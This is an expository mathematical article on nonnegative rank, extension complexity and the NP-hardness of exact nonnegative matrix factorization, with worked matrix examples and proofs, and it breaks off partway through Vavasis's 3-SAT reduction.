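# Nonnegative Rank and the Computational Complexity of Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization

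## What exact nonnegative factorization asks, and how to picture it

An exact nonnegative factorization writes a matrix X of nonnegative numbers as the product WH of two other nonnegative matrices, where X is m × n, W is m × r and H is r × n. Each row of X is a data point, and each row of H is a feature. Row i of W lists how much of each feature to add to get data point i. Because no entry is negative, a feature can only add to a data point, never cancel part of what another feature contributed. In topic modelling, a typical application described in *A Singly-Exponential Time Algorithm for Computing Nonnegative Rank* (Moitra, 2018), the data points are documents, each a list of word counts, and the features are topics, each a distribution over words.

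The inner dimension r of the factorization is the number of features. The smallest r for which X has an exact nonnegative factorization is its nonnegative rank, rank+(X), and a factorization that reaches this number is a minimal factorization. Most practical work uses an approximation, X ≈ WH, and Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank*, remark that the approximate problem has received far more attention than the exact one. The theory of hardness and lower bounds, however, starts from exact equality.

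In any factorization, one can reorder the features or rescale them, for example by doubling a feature and halving all of its coefficients, without changing the product WH. These changes are called the trivial ambiguity, and a claim that a factorization is unique always means unique apart from them.

### Three descriptions of one number

The nonnegative rank has three equivalent definitions, which are used interchangeably in proofs. The first is the smallest r for which X = WH, where W and H are nonnegative and W has r columns. The second comes from expanding this product one feature at a time. Let wₖ be column k of W and hₖ be row k of H. Then X = w₁h₁ + … + wᵣhᵣ, where wₖhₖ is the m-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is W(i,k) times H(k,j). All rows of such a table are multiples of hₖ, so the table has rank one. The nonnegative rank is then the smallest number of nonnegative rank-one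 tables that add up to X.

The remaining definition is geometric. Row i of X equals W(i,1)h₁ + … + W(i,r)hᵣ, a combination of the features with nonnegative coefficients. All such combinations of h₁, …, hᵣ form a cone with its tip at the origin. So the nonnegative rank is also the smallest number of nonnegative vectors whose cone contains every row of X. Cohen and Rothblum (1993), in *Nonnegative Ranks, Decompositions, and Factorizations of Nonnegative Matrices*, proved that the definitions are equivalent and that using columns instead of rows gives the same number.

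Ordinary rank has the same definition without the sign condition: it is the smallest inner dimension for which X = WH with entries of any sign. Removing a condition can only lower the minimum, so the ordinary rank never exceeds the nonnegative rank. For a bound from above, let I be an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both X = IX and X = XI are exact nonnegative factorizations, with inner dimensions m and n. Hence

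rank(X) ≤ rank+(X) ≤ min(m, n).

When X has rank one, its nonnegative rank is also one. In this case X = wh for some column w and row h, which may contain negative numbers. Every product of an entry of w with an entry of h is an entry of X, so it is nonnegative. Replacing all the entries of w and h by their absolute values therefore leaves X unchanged and makes both factors nonnegative.

### Polytopes between polytopes

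We can delete any row of X that is all zeros and divide every other row by the sum of its entries. This changes the coefficients in W but not the features, so the nonnegative rank stays the same. We can also rescale each feature so that its entries sum to one, adjusting W to keep WH unchanged. The entries of row i of WH then add up to W(i,1) + … + W(i,r). Since row i of X adds up to 1, the coefficients in each row of W must also sum to one. Each data point is therefore a weighted average of the features.

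The nonnegative vectors of length n whose entries sum to one form a simplex, which is a segment for n = 2, a triangle for n = 3, and a tetrahedron for n = 4. The data points lie inside this simplex. Their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, is the inner polytope. The features must lie in the simplex because they are nonnegative, and their convex hull must contain the inner polytope because every data point is a weighted average of features. An exact nonnegative factorization with r features therefore corresponds to a polytope with at most r corners that contains the inner polytope and lies inside the simplex. The nonnegative rank is the smallest number of corners such a polytope can have.

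When X has rank two, the data points lie on a line, so two of them are the ends of a segment that contains the rest. Those two rows of X are nonnegative and can serve as the features, so the nonnegative rank is also two. Cohen and Rothblum give this argument and deduce that the two ranks are equal for any matrix with fewer than four rows or fewer than four columns. Such a matrix has either rank at most two or rank three, which already equals the upper bound min(m, n) on the nonnegative rank. From rank three on, equality can fail, because points in a plane can form a polygon with many corners, and three features may not be enough to enclose it without leaving the simplex.

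The data points of a rank-d matrix lie in a flat of dimension d − 1, which is a plane for rank three and a three-dimensional space for rank four. In the equal-rank case there are only d features. Every row of X is a combination of them, so they span the same d-dimensional space as the rows, and every feature lies in the flat. The outer polytope is therefore the slice of the simplex that lies in the flat, rather than the whole simplex. A polytope with d corners in d − 1 dimensions is a simplex, so the question becomes whether some triangle (or tetrahedron, or higher simplex) contains the data points and stays inside the slice. Vavasis (2008), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, named this the intermediate simplex problem. Kubjas and Metsälampi (2026), in *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion*, extend the picture to matrices with missing entries.

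With more than d features the flat is no longer a prison. Gillis and Glineur treat separately the problem in which the features must stay in the flat, because its answer is only an upper bound on the nonnegative rank. A small case shows the difference. Take the six rows that arise from (0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1) by shifting the entries around in a circle. This matrix has rank three, and its data points are the corners of a hexagon that fills the whole slice. Features inside the plane would have to be the six corners themselves. Yet five features suffice:

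```
(1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1)
(0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0)
(0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
```

For instance, (0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1) is the sum of the second and third vectors in this list. The five features are the corners of a solid body that contains the hexagon and extends on both sides of the plane. Four features are too few, so the nonnegative rank is five.

### A matrix of rank three that needs four features

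The standard example of a gap between the two ranks is this 4-by-4 matrix:

```
row 1:  1 1 0 0
row 2:  1 0 1 0
row 3:  0 1 0 1
row 4:  0 0 1 1
```

The matrix appeared in print in 1974, when Thomas used it to answer a question that Berman and Plemmons had posed in *SIAM Review* the year before. Cohen and Rothblum credit the matrix to Herbert Robbins.

Its rank is three. Rows 1 and 4 add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do rows 2 and 3, so row 4 equals row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1. The first three rows are linearly independent. Ordinary rank allows the subtraction in that relation, but a nonnegative factorization does not.

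To see that the nonnegative rank is four, pick out the positive entries at (row 1, column 1), (row 2, column 3), (row 3, column 2) and (row 4, column 4). Suppose that a single nonnegative rank-one term wh were positive at two of them, say at (1, 1) and (2, 3). Then w is positive in rows 1 and 2, and h is positive in columns 1 and 3. So the term is also positive at (1, 3). But X has a zero there, and the other terms have no negative entries with which to cancel the excess. The same thing happens with every other pair:

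| Two chosen entries | Zero of X that the term would have to break |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 1) and (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 1) and (4, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 3) and (4, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (3, 2) and (4, 4) | (4, 2) |

Each of the four entries needs a rank-one term of its own, so any factorization has at least four features. Four are enough because the matrix has four rows.

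A fooling set is a set of positive entries, no two of which can share a rank-one term. The nonnegative rank is at least the size of any fooling set, a rule called the fooling set bound. Cohen and Rothblum attribute this observation to an anonymous referee. A fooling set is the simplest kind of lower-bound certificate because anyone can check it by looking up a few zeros.

The nested picture gives a second proof. Halving each row of X makes its entries sum to one. The plane through the four data points then cuts the tetrahedron in a square, made up of the points (a, b, ½ − b, ½ − a) with a and b each ranging from 0 to ½. The data points are the corners of this square, so X is, up to scale, the square's slack matrix, which lists the distance from each corner to each side. Three features would have to form a triangle that contains the square and also lies inside it, which is impossible.

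If we add 0.1 to every entry of the matrix, the second proof still works but the first does not. The fooling set bound depends only on where the zeros are, and it is only one for any matrix without zeros, because no two entries can form a fooling set. Geometrically, the outer square stays where it was and the inner square shrinks to about 69 percent of the outer one's area. A triangle inside a square covers at most half of it, so no triangle inside the outer square can contain the inner one. Three features are therefore still too few, and the nonnegative rank is still four.

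### What it means for the problem to be hard

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as the cube. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the ordinary rank of a matrix in polynomial time. A search through all settings of p true-or-false variables takes 2 to the power p steps, so each additional variable doubles the work.

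Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by comparing it with 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. A literal is a variable or its negation, and each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₅". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that decides every instance. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. One proves this by translating any instance of 3-SAT, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer.

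Vavasis gave such a translation for the equal-rank case, so computing the nonnegative rank is also NP-hard. As Moitra points out, this only rules out (if P ≠ NP) an exact algorithm whose running time is polynomial in m, n and r together. An exact algorithm could still be fast whenever r, the number of features, is small.

### Why one might want canonical features, and four questions to keep apart

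Nonnegative factorization also matters to researchers who study the inside of neural networks. Recording the activations of one layer (the numbers its units output) over many inputs gives a matrix with one row per input. If the layer outputs no negative numbers, a minimal factorization would give the fewest parts needed to build its responses by addition. If that factorization were also unique up to trivial ambiguity, its parts would form a canonical feature basis. Two people working separately would find the same features, and could reasonably attribute them to the network rather than to their method. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use "canonical" for units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They found that sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to extract features, do not meet this standard. Small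 ones miss features that larger ones find, and a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful. They proved a uniqueness theorem for sparse features under a richness assumption on the data, and about 70 percent of the features in their autoencoders of size 4K had a match in every larger one. However, their features may have negative entries, so the theorem does not concern nonnegative factorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers classical nonnegative factorization unsuitable for activations because they can be negative too.

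The hope for a canonical basis combines four questions, and the known results for each are very different. The first is whether X has an exact nonnegative factorization with a given number of features. The second is whether an algorithm can find W and H in reasonable time. The third is whether a known factorization is minimal. Finding one with r features proves only that the nonnegative rank is at most r, and ruling out r − 1 takes a separate argument, such as a fooling set. The fourth is whether the minimal factorization is unique up to trivial ambiguity.

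The 4-by-4 matrix X has more than one minimal factorization. X = IX and X = XI are both trivial to find and have four features, and the fooling set proves that four is the minimum. In IX, the features are the rows of X, which are the corners of the square. In XI, they are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), the corners of the tetrahedron around the square. No reordering or rescaling turns one set of features into the other.

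## 1991–1993: polytopes, communication and the first algorithm

In 1986 and 1987 E. R. Swart circulated a proposed proof that P = NP. It used a linear program to solve the travelling salesman problem, the NP-hard task of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, so a correct program of polynomial size would have proved P = NP. Swart's program had about N⁸ variables for N cities. Many of these were auxiliary, and it was hard to tell what they achieved. Mihalis Yannakakis, who recounts the episode in *On Extended LP Formulations* (2011), set out to learn what auxiliary variables can achieve in principle. He proved in *Expressing Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Linear Programs* (1991) that the answer depends on the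 nonnegative rank of a particular matrix.

### Polytopes as shadows

A facet of a polytope is a face of the highest dimension, such as a side of a polygon or a flat face of a solid. Describing a polytope by linear inequalities takes one inequality per facet, and the polytopes of combinatorial optimisation often have exponentially many. Adding auxiliary variables can reduce the number of inequalities, because a polytope with many facets may be the shadow (the image under a linear map) of a higher-dimensional polytope with few. A linear function can then be maximised over the shadow by maximising the corresponding function over the higher-dimensional polytope.

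*Lifting for Simplicity* (Fawzi, Gouveia and colleagues, 2020) uses the permutahedron to show how much this can reduce the number of inequalities. The permutahedron's corners are the N! reorderings of the list (1, 2, …, N), and it has 2ᴺ − 2 facets. It is also a projection of the polytope of N-by-N nonnegative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one, and that polytope has only N² facets. For N = 20, that means 400 inequalities instead of more than a million.

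Such a description is called an extended formulation. The extension complexity of a polytope P is the smallest number of facets of any polytope that projects linearly onto P.

Now let P have corners v₁, …, vₘ and n facets, where facet j comes from the inequality aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ. (The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up.) The slack matrix S of P has a row for each corner and a column for each facet, with entries

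S(i, j) = bⱼ − aⱼ·vᵢ.

This number measures how far corner i is from violating inequality j. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the corner lies on the facet. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number rescales a column of S, which does not change the nonnegative rank.

Yannakakis's theorem, in its modern form, is that the extension complexity of P equals rank+(S).

### Why the two numbers are equal

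The proof turns a factorization into a polytope, and then a polytope into a factorization.

Suppose first that S = WH is a minimal factorization with r features. Introduce r auxiliary variables z₁, …, zᵣ, all required to be nonnegative, and impose one equation for each facet j of P:

bⱼ − aⱼ·x = z₁H(1, j) + … + zᵣH(r, j).

Let Q be the set of all pairs (x, z) that satisfy these conditions. The right-hand side is never negative, so if (x, z) lies in Q, then x satisfies every inequality of P. The projection of Q onto the x-coordinates therefore lies inside P. For each corner vᵢ of P, we can take row i of W as z, and the equations hold because S = WH. So the projection contains every corner of P and, since it is convex, all of P. The only inequalities in the description of Q are the r conditions zₖ ≥ 0, so Q has at most r facets. Q is also bounded, because the slacks of P are bounded and no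 row of H is zero. If a row were zero, we could drop it and the matching column of W, and the factorization would not be minimal. Hence the extension complexity is at most rank+(S).

For the other direction, suppose that some polytope Q with r facets projects onto P, and let its facet inequalities be cₖ·y ≤ dₖ. For each corner vᵢ of P, choose a point yᵢ of Q that projects to vᵢ, and let W(i, k) be the slack of yᵢ in the k-th inequality. These slacks are nonnegative because yᵢ lies in Q.

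To get H, take facet inequality j of P. Since P is the shadow of Q, this inequality also holds on all of Q when read as an inequality about y. By Farkas's lemma, any inequality that holds throughout a polytope is a combination of the polytope's facet inequalities with nonnegative weights, possibly loosened by a constant. Here the constant is zero, because the inequality is tight somewhere on P. So there are nonnegative weights H(1, j), …, H(r, j) such that, for every y in Q, the slack in inequality j of P equals H(1, j) times the slack of y in the first inequality of Q, plus H(2, j) times its slack in the second, and so on. Setting y = yᵢ gives S(i, j) = W(i, 1)H(1, j) + … + W(i, r)H(r, j). This is an exact nonnegative factorization with r features, so rank+(S) is at most the extension complexity.

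Yannakakis counted variables and constraints together, so the 1991 theorem determines the size of the best linear program only up to a constant factor. Kaibel's *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization* (2011) counts only inequalities, and the theorem then gives the size exactly. In *Lifts of Convex Sets and Cone Factorizations* (2011), Gouveia, Parrilo and Thomas extended the argument to convex sets that are not polytopes, such as the disk, by replacing nonnegative vectors with elements of other cones.

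The theorem is about slack matrices, a special case of the nested-polytope picture. Gillis and Glineur point out that a slack matrix arises when the inner polytope fills the outer slice. For an ordinary data matrix, there is usually some room between the two.

### The regular hexagon

A linear map turns the regular hexagon into one whose corners have whole-number coordinates, without changing any slack. The inequalities at the top of this table define the new hexagon's six sides, and the table is its slack matrix.

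| Corner (x, y) | x ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 | y − x ≤ 1 | x ≥ −1 | y ≥ −1 | x − y ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are the six shifted copies of (0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1) from the earlier example of five features for a rank-three matrix. Each slack is a linear combination of 1, x and y (the slack in y − x ≤ 1, for instance, is 1 + x − y), so every column is a combination of three fixed columns and the rank is at most three. It is exactly three because the first three rows are linearly independent. In the same way, the slack matrix of any d-dimensional polytope has rank d + 1, however many corners and facets the polytope has.

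With the five features in the order in which they appeared before, the coefficients are:

```
        (1, 0):   0 0 2 1 0
        (1, 1):   0 1 1 0 0
        (0, 1):   0 1 0 0 1
       (−1, 0):   0 0 0 1 2
      (−1, −1):   1 0 0 0 1
       (0, −1):   1 0 1 0 0
```

For example, the first row is twice (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) plus (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), which equals (0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0).

We can now follow the proof and build the larger polytope. There are five auxiliary variables and six equations, among them 1 − x = z₁ + z₅ and 1 + y = 2z₂ + z₄. Solving them leaves three free coordinates, z₁, z₂ and x, with

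- y = z₂ − z₁
- z₃ = 1 + x − z₂
- z₄ = 1 − z₁ − z₂
- z₅ = 1 − x − z₁

The conditions z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₄ ≥ 0 confine the point (z₁, z₂) to a triangle. The other two conditions keep x between z₂ − 1 and 1 − z₁. The result is a triangular prism with slanted ends, which has five facets (three sides and two ends). Its six corners project onto the six corners of the hexagon.

| Corner of the prism (z₁, z₂, x) | Its shadow (x, z₂ − z₁) |
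|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Four facets would not be enough. A polytope with at most four facets is a segment, triangle, quadrilateral or tetrahedron, so it has at most four corners. Projecting a polytope never adds corners, and the hexagon has six. The hexagon's extension complexity is therefore five, and by the theorem the nonnegative rank is also five, as stated earlier.

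Unlike the regular hexagon, some irregular hexagons are not the projection of any polytope with five facets. *Spectrahedral Lifts of Convex Sets* (2018) gives an example with corners (0, −1), (1, −1), (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Its slack matrix has zeros in the same places as the regular hexagon's, but its nonnegative rank is six, so nonnegative rank depends on the sizes of the positive entries as well as their positions.

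### Covering the positive entries with rectangles

Yannakakis knew of no technique for estimating the nonnegative rank, and suggested looking at its two parts separately. Dropping the sign condition leaves the ordinary rank, which is always small for a slack matrix and so gives a weak lower bound. We get a combinatorial problem if we instead keep only the pattern of zero and positive entries.

A rectangle is a set of rows and a set of columns, not necessarily adjacent, for which every entry of X where they meet is positive. As in the fooling set argument, a feature's rank-one table wₖhₖ can be positive only where X is, so the rows where wₖ is positive and the columns where hₖ is positive form a rectangle. Every positive entry of X must be positive in at least one of these tables, so r features give at most r rectangles that together cover all the positive entries. The smallest number of rectangles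 that cover these entries is the rectangle covering bound, and it never exceeds the nonnegative rank.

The rectangle covering bound is at least as strong as the fooling set bound, since no rectangle can contain two members of a fooling set. It is sometimes stronger, as with the 5-by-5 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is (i − j)², which Baeckelant, Vandaele and Gillis (2026) use in *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers*. This matrix has zeros only on the diagonal. Its largest fooling set has three entries, but covering its positive entries takes four rectangles.

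For the regular hexagon, the bound is exact. The matrix has 24 positive entries, and no rectangle contains more than six of them, so four rectangles could cover them only if they did not overlap. A short check rules that out, and the factorization above provides a cover with five. But the irregular hexagon's matrix has the same zero pattern, so its bound is also five, one less than its nonnegative rank.

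The zero pattern can still determine extension complexity up to a constant factor. A data point's zeros depend only on which features it uses, so r features produce at most 2ʳ different zero patterns. The N! corners of the permutahedron all have different patterns, so its extension complexity is at least log₂(N!), which grows like N log N. Michel Goemans found an extended formulation of that order. For N = 20, any extended formulation needs at least 62 facets.

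The rectangle covering bound also has an interpretation in communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds part of the input. Let Alice know a corner of P and Bob a facet. They want to establish that the corner does not lie on the facet. In a nondeterministic protocol they may use a hint from someone who knows both inputs, but they don't trust the hint and must be able to check it. A cover by rectangles provides such a protocol:

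1. The hint is the number of a rectangle in the cover.
2. Alice checks that the row of her corner belongs to the rectangle.
3. Bob checks that the column of his facet belongs to it.

Both checks can succeed only if the entry is positive, which means the corner is off the facet. The hint's length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rectangles, rounded up. Conversely, any such protocol gives a covering by rectangles. Alice's decision to accept a given hint depends only on her corner and Bob's only on his facet, so the pairs for which both accept it form a rectangle. The nondeterministic communication complexity is therefore the logarithm of the rectangle covering bound, up to rounding.

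This reading makes it easy to see when the bound is too weak. Consider the polytope with one corner for each way to divide N people into pairs, where N is even. In any group with an odd number of members, at least one person must be paired with someone outside the group, which gives a facet inequality. A corner is off the facet when more than one pair crosses the group's boundary. Two crossing pairs are a sufficient hint, because Alice can check that they belong to her pairing and Bob can check that they cross. Naming them takes about 4 log₂ N bits, so about N⁴ rectangles are enough for these facets, and no argument based on zeros alone can show that this polytope needs exponentially many inequalities. Yannakakis suspected that the number of inequalities needed was far above N⁴, and it later proved to be exponential.

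The obstacle was general, since almost all lower bounds on extension complexity known at the time were lower bounds on the number of rectangles, according to *Combinatorial Bounds on Nonnegative Rank and Extended Formulations* (2011).

Yannakakis did refute Swart's approach, but with a different argument. Swart's linear program treated all cities alike, and Yannakakis proved that any linear program for the travelling salesman problem with this symmetry must have exponential size. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* removed the symmetry condition about twenty years later.

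### The first algorithm

Cohen and Rothblum studied the nonnegative rank of arbitrary nonnegative matrices as a problem in linear algebra. By 1993, researchers in several fields had come across it independently. In chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, it had appeared as "self-modeling curve resolution", which Moitra gives as its first introduction.

Demographers had already encountered nonnegative rank in tables of marriages, with rows for grooms' age groups and columns for brides'. In 1969, Louis Henry proposed that such a table is a sum of "panmictic components", each representing a circle of people who are indifferent to a partner's exact age within some range. Within a circle, the number of marriages between two age groups is proportional to the number of available men in one times the number of available women in the other, so the circle's table has rank one.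 The nonnegative rank of the full table is the smallest number of circles that could account for the marriages.

In probability, nonnegative rank counts the values a hidden quantity needs in order to explain a correlation. Let X(i, j) be the probability that one random quantity takes its i-th value and another takes its j-th. If the two are independent, this table has rank one. If they are correlated, one can look for a third, unobserved quantity that makes them independent once its value is known. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti studied such explanations in 1981, in connection with quantum mechanics. When the hidden quantity has r possible values, X is a weighted average of r rank-one tables, one for each value. Cohen and Rothblum showed that the smallest possible r is rank+(X).

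Their algorithm begins by writing the definition out as a system of equations. Fix r, and treat every entry of W and H as an unknown. That makes r(m + n) unknowns, which must all be nonnegative and must satisfy one equation for each entry of X:

W(i, 1)H(1, j) + … + W(i, r)H(r, j) = X(i, j).

The system has a real solution exactly when the nonnegative rank of X is at most r. For the regular hexagon and r = 4, the system has 36 equations in 48 unknowns and no nonnegative solution. For r = 5, it has 60 unknowns, and the factorization above is a solution.

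The equations contain products of unknowns, so linear programming cannot solve them. But Alfred Tarski had found a method that decides whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It eliminates the unknowns and leaves an equivalent condition on the coefficients. For example, x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² ≥ 4c. To find the nonnegative rank, one runs such a method in a binary search over r between rank(X) and min(m, n).

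This showed that the nonnegative rank is computable, which is not obvious because there are infinitely many candidates for W and H. However, the computation it requires is enormous. Using a method that James Renegar published in 1992, Cohen and Rothblum bounded the number of additions and multiplications by (6mn) to a power proportional to m²n². Their bound covers the harder task of finding a condition that works for every m-by-n matrix at once. For a single given matrix, Moitra puts the time for p polynomial conditions of degree D in k unknowns at roughly (Dp) to a power proportional to k. Here k is r(m + n), so the running time is exponential in m and n even if r is only three. With 1,000 data points of length 100 and three features, there are 3,300 unknowns. Doubling the number of data points nearly doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the running time.

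Cohen and Rothblum formally posed one open problem, which concerns matrices X whose entries are all rational (fractions of whole numbers). They asked whether the nonnegative rank of such a matrix stays the same if W and H must also be rational, rather than containing any real numbers. They proved that it does when X has rank at most two. Tarski's method could not settle the general question because it decides whether real solutions exist, not whether rational ones do. Examples found more than two decades later showed that the two ranks can differ.

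Cohen and Rothblum had not proved that the problem is hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all matrices remained conceivable. It was also unknown whether the exponent in their running time had to grow with m and n when the number of features is fixed. Yannakakis asked for techniques to compute or bound the nonnegative rank, and for a proof that the matching and travelling salesman polytopes have no polynomial-size linear program, symmetric or not.

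## 2007–2009: Vavasis proves that exact factorization is NP-hard

By the early 2000s, nonnegative factorization had become a common tool for finding features in images and text. Its algorithms were heuristics, most of which repeatedly improved a first guess, and none was guaranteed to find the best factorization. Vavasis suspected that this was because the problem itself was hard, and noted that nobody seemed to have proved it. His proof circulated from 2007 and appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization* in 2009.

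Vavasis proved that, given a nonnegative matrix X of rank d, it is NP-hard to decide whether X has an exact nonnegative factorization with d features. Computing the nonnegative rank is therefore also NP-hard. So is finding the best approximation with d features, because the smallest possible error is zero if and only if an exact factorization exists.

The proof reduces the unknowns to one small matrix, turns the search for that matrix into a geometric problem, and then translates 3-SAT into that problem.

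### One small matrix of unknowns

Gaussian elimination quickly gives an ordinary factorization X = W₀H₀, where W₀ has d columns, H₀ has d rows, and entries may be negative. Now let X = WH be any exact nonnegative factorization with d features. The d columns of W span the same space as the columns of X, and so do the columns of W₀. Hence W = W₀P for some invertible d-by-d matrix P. For the same reason, H = QH₀ for some invertible d-by-d matrix Q. Substituting both into WH = W₀H₀ gives W₀PQH₀ = W₀H₀. The columns of W₀ are linearly independent, and so are the rows of H₀, so we can cancel them and get PQ = I. Therefore

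W = W₀Q⁻¹ and H = QH₀.

Every invertible Q satisfies the equation X = WH, so we only need to find one for which W₀Q⁻¹ and QH₀ have no negative entries. For 1,000 data points of length 100 and three features, Q has 9 unknown entries, while W and H together have 3,300. The conditions on QH₀ are linear in the entries of Q, but those on W₀Q⁻¹ are not, because the entries of an inverse are ratios of polynomials.

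Any two factorizations with d features are related by such a matrix. If Q has a single positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, it only reorders and rescales the features, which is the trivial ambiguity. Any other Q that passes the sign test gives a different set of features. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) applies the same relation to the singular value decomposition, a standard way to compute an ordinary factorization.

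The argument works only when there are exactly d features. With more, some can lie outside the space spanned by the data, as happens with the five features of the regular hexagon.

### The intermediate simplex problem

After deleting zero rows of X and rescaling the others, we can choose W₀ so that its last column consists of ones. Row i of W₀ then has the form (xᵢ, 1), where xᵢ is a point in d − 1 dimensions. Each column h of H₀ gives a linear inequality (x, 1)h ≥ 0, and these n inequalities define a polyhedron P, which may be unbounded. The entry X(i, j) is the slack of point i in inequality j. Since X is nonnegative, all the points lie in P.

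Now rescale the features so that each row of Q also ends in a one, and write row k as (gₖ, 1). Row k of H lists the slacks of the point gₖ in the n inequalities, so H is nonnegative exactly when g₁, …, g_d all lie in P. The equation W₀ = WQ gives, row by row,

(xᵢ, 1) = W(i, 1)(g₁, 1) + … + W(i, d)(g_d, 1).

The last coordinate forces the coefficients to add up to one, so W is nonnegative exactly when every data point is a weighted average of g₁, …, g_d. Both conditions hold when the simplex with corners g₁, …, g_d contains all the points and lies inside P.

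To go the other way, we take points inside a polyhedron and record the slack of each point in each inequality, which gives a nonnegative matrix. The matrix has rank d if the points do not all lie in one hyperplane and the inequalities satisfy a similar condition. Both translations take polynomial time, so the equal-rank case and the intermediate simplex problem are equally hard. Cohen and Rothblum had already related nonnegative rank to a similar geometric problem, and Vavasis reworked the details to confirm the running time.

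### Two triangles for the same four points

To encode a true-or-false variable, the proof needs an instance with exactly two solutions. Take the unit square as the polyhedron, and place four points in it: (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles contain the points and stay inside the square:

- the left triangle, with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, ½)
- the right triangle, with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, ½)

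No other triangle works. The points (0, ½) and (1, ½) lie on the left and right sides of the square, and a triangle inside the square can contain such a point only at a corner or on an edge that runs along that side. No triangle has two parallel edges, so the triangle cannot have edges along both sides. If both points were corners, the segment between them would be an edge, and the triangle would lie entirely above or below it and miss one of the other two points. So one point is a corner and the opposite edge runs along the other side. If the corner is (1, ½), the lines from it through (½, ¼) and (½, ¾) reach the left side at (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the edge must be the whole left side. The other case is the mirror image.

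Measuring each point against the four sides turns the picture into a matrix. Multiplying all slacks by four makes them whole numbers.

| Point | x ≥ 0 | x ≤ 1 | y ≥ 0 | y ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ½) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, ½) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (½, ¼) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (½, ¾) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, and the rank is three. The left triangle gives this factorization:

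```
0 4 2 2       2 2 0
4 0 2 2   =   0 0 2   ×   0 1 0 1
2 2 1 3       2 0 1       0 1 1 0
2 2 3 1       0 2 1       2 0 1 1
```

The right triangle gives this one:

```
0 4 2 2       0 0 2
4 0 2 2   =   2 2 0   ×   1 0 0 1
2 2 1 3       2 0 1       1 0 1 0
2 2 3 1       0 2 1       0 2 1 1
```

In both cases the rows of the last matrix are the features, which are the slacks of the triangle's corners, with the third feature doubled to avoid fractions. The two sets have no feature in common, even after rescaling. Preferring the smaller or sparser set would not decide between them, because swapping the first two columns turns one set into the other. The matrix therefore has no canonical feature basis, although it has only two minimal factorizations up to trivial ambiguity.

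The matrix Q that takes the first set of features to the second is

```
 1/2  -1/2   1/2
-1/2   1/2   1/2
  1     1     0
```

For instance, half of (0, 1, 0, 1) minus half of (0, 1, 1, 0) plus half of (2, 0, 1, 1) is (1, 0, 0, 1). The subtraction is allowed because the result is still nonnegative. This Q is its own inverse, so it also takes the second set back to the first.

### From logical formulas to simplices

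Take a 3-SAT formula with p variables and q clauses. Vavasis's construction gives each variable xᵢ three coordinates sᵢ, tᵢ and uᵢ, and each clause one coordinate vⱼ. The space therefore has 3p + q dimensions, and a simplex in it has 3p + q + 1 corners. The polyhedron requires

0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ, 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ uᵢ, 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1 and vⱼ ≥ 0.

For a given uᵢ, the pair (sᵢ, tᵢ) ranges over a square with side uᵢ. Dividing by uᵢ turns this square into the unit square of the two-triangle gadget.

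The points that the simplex has to contain are:

1. the origin;
2. for each clause j, the point with vⱼ = 1 and zeros elsewhere;
3. for each variable, the four gadget points at half size, with uᵢ = ½, zeros in the coordinates of the other variables, and ones in all clause coordinates;
4. one further point, the check point, which enforces the clauses.

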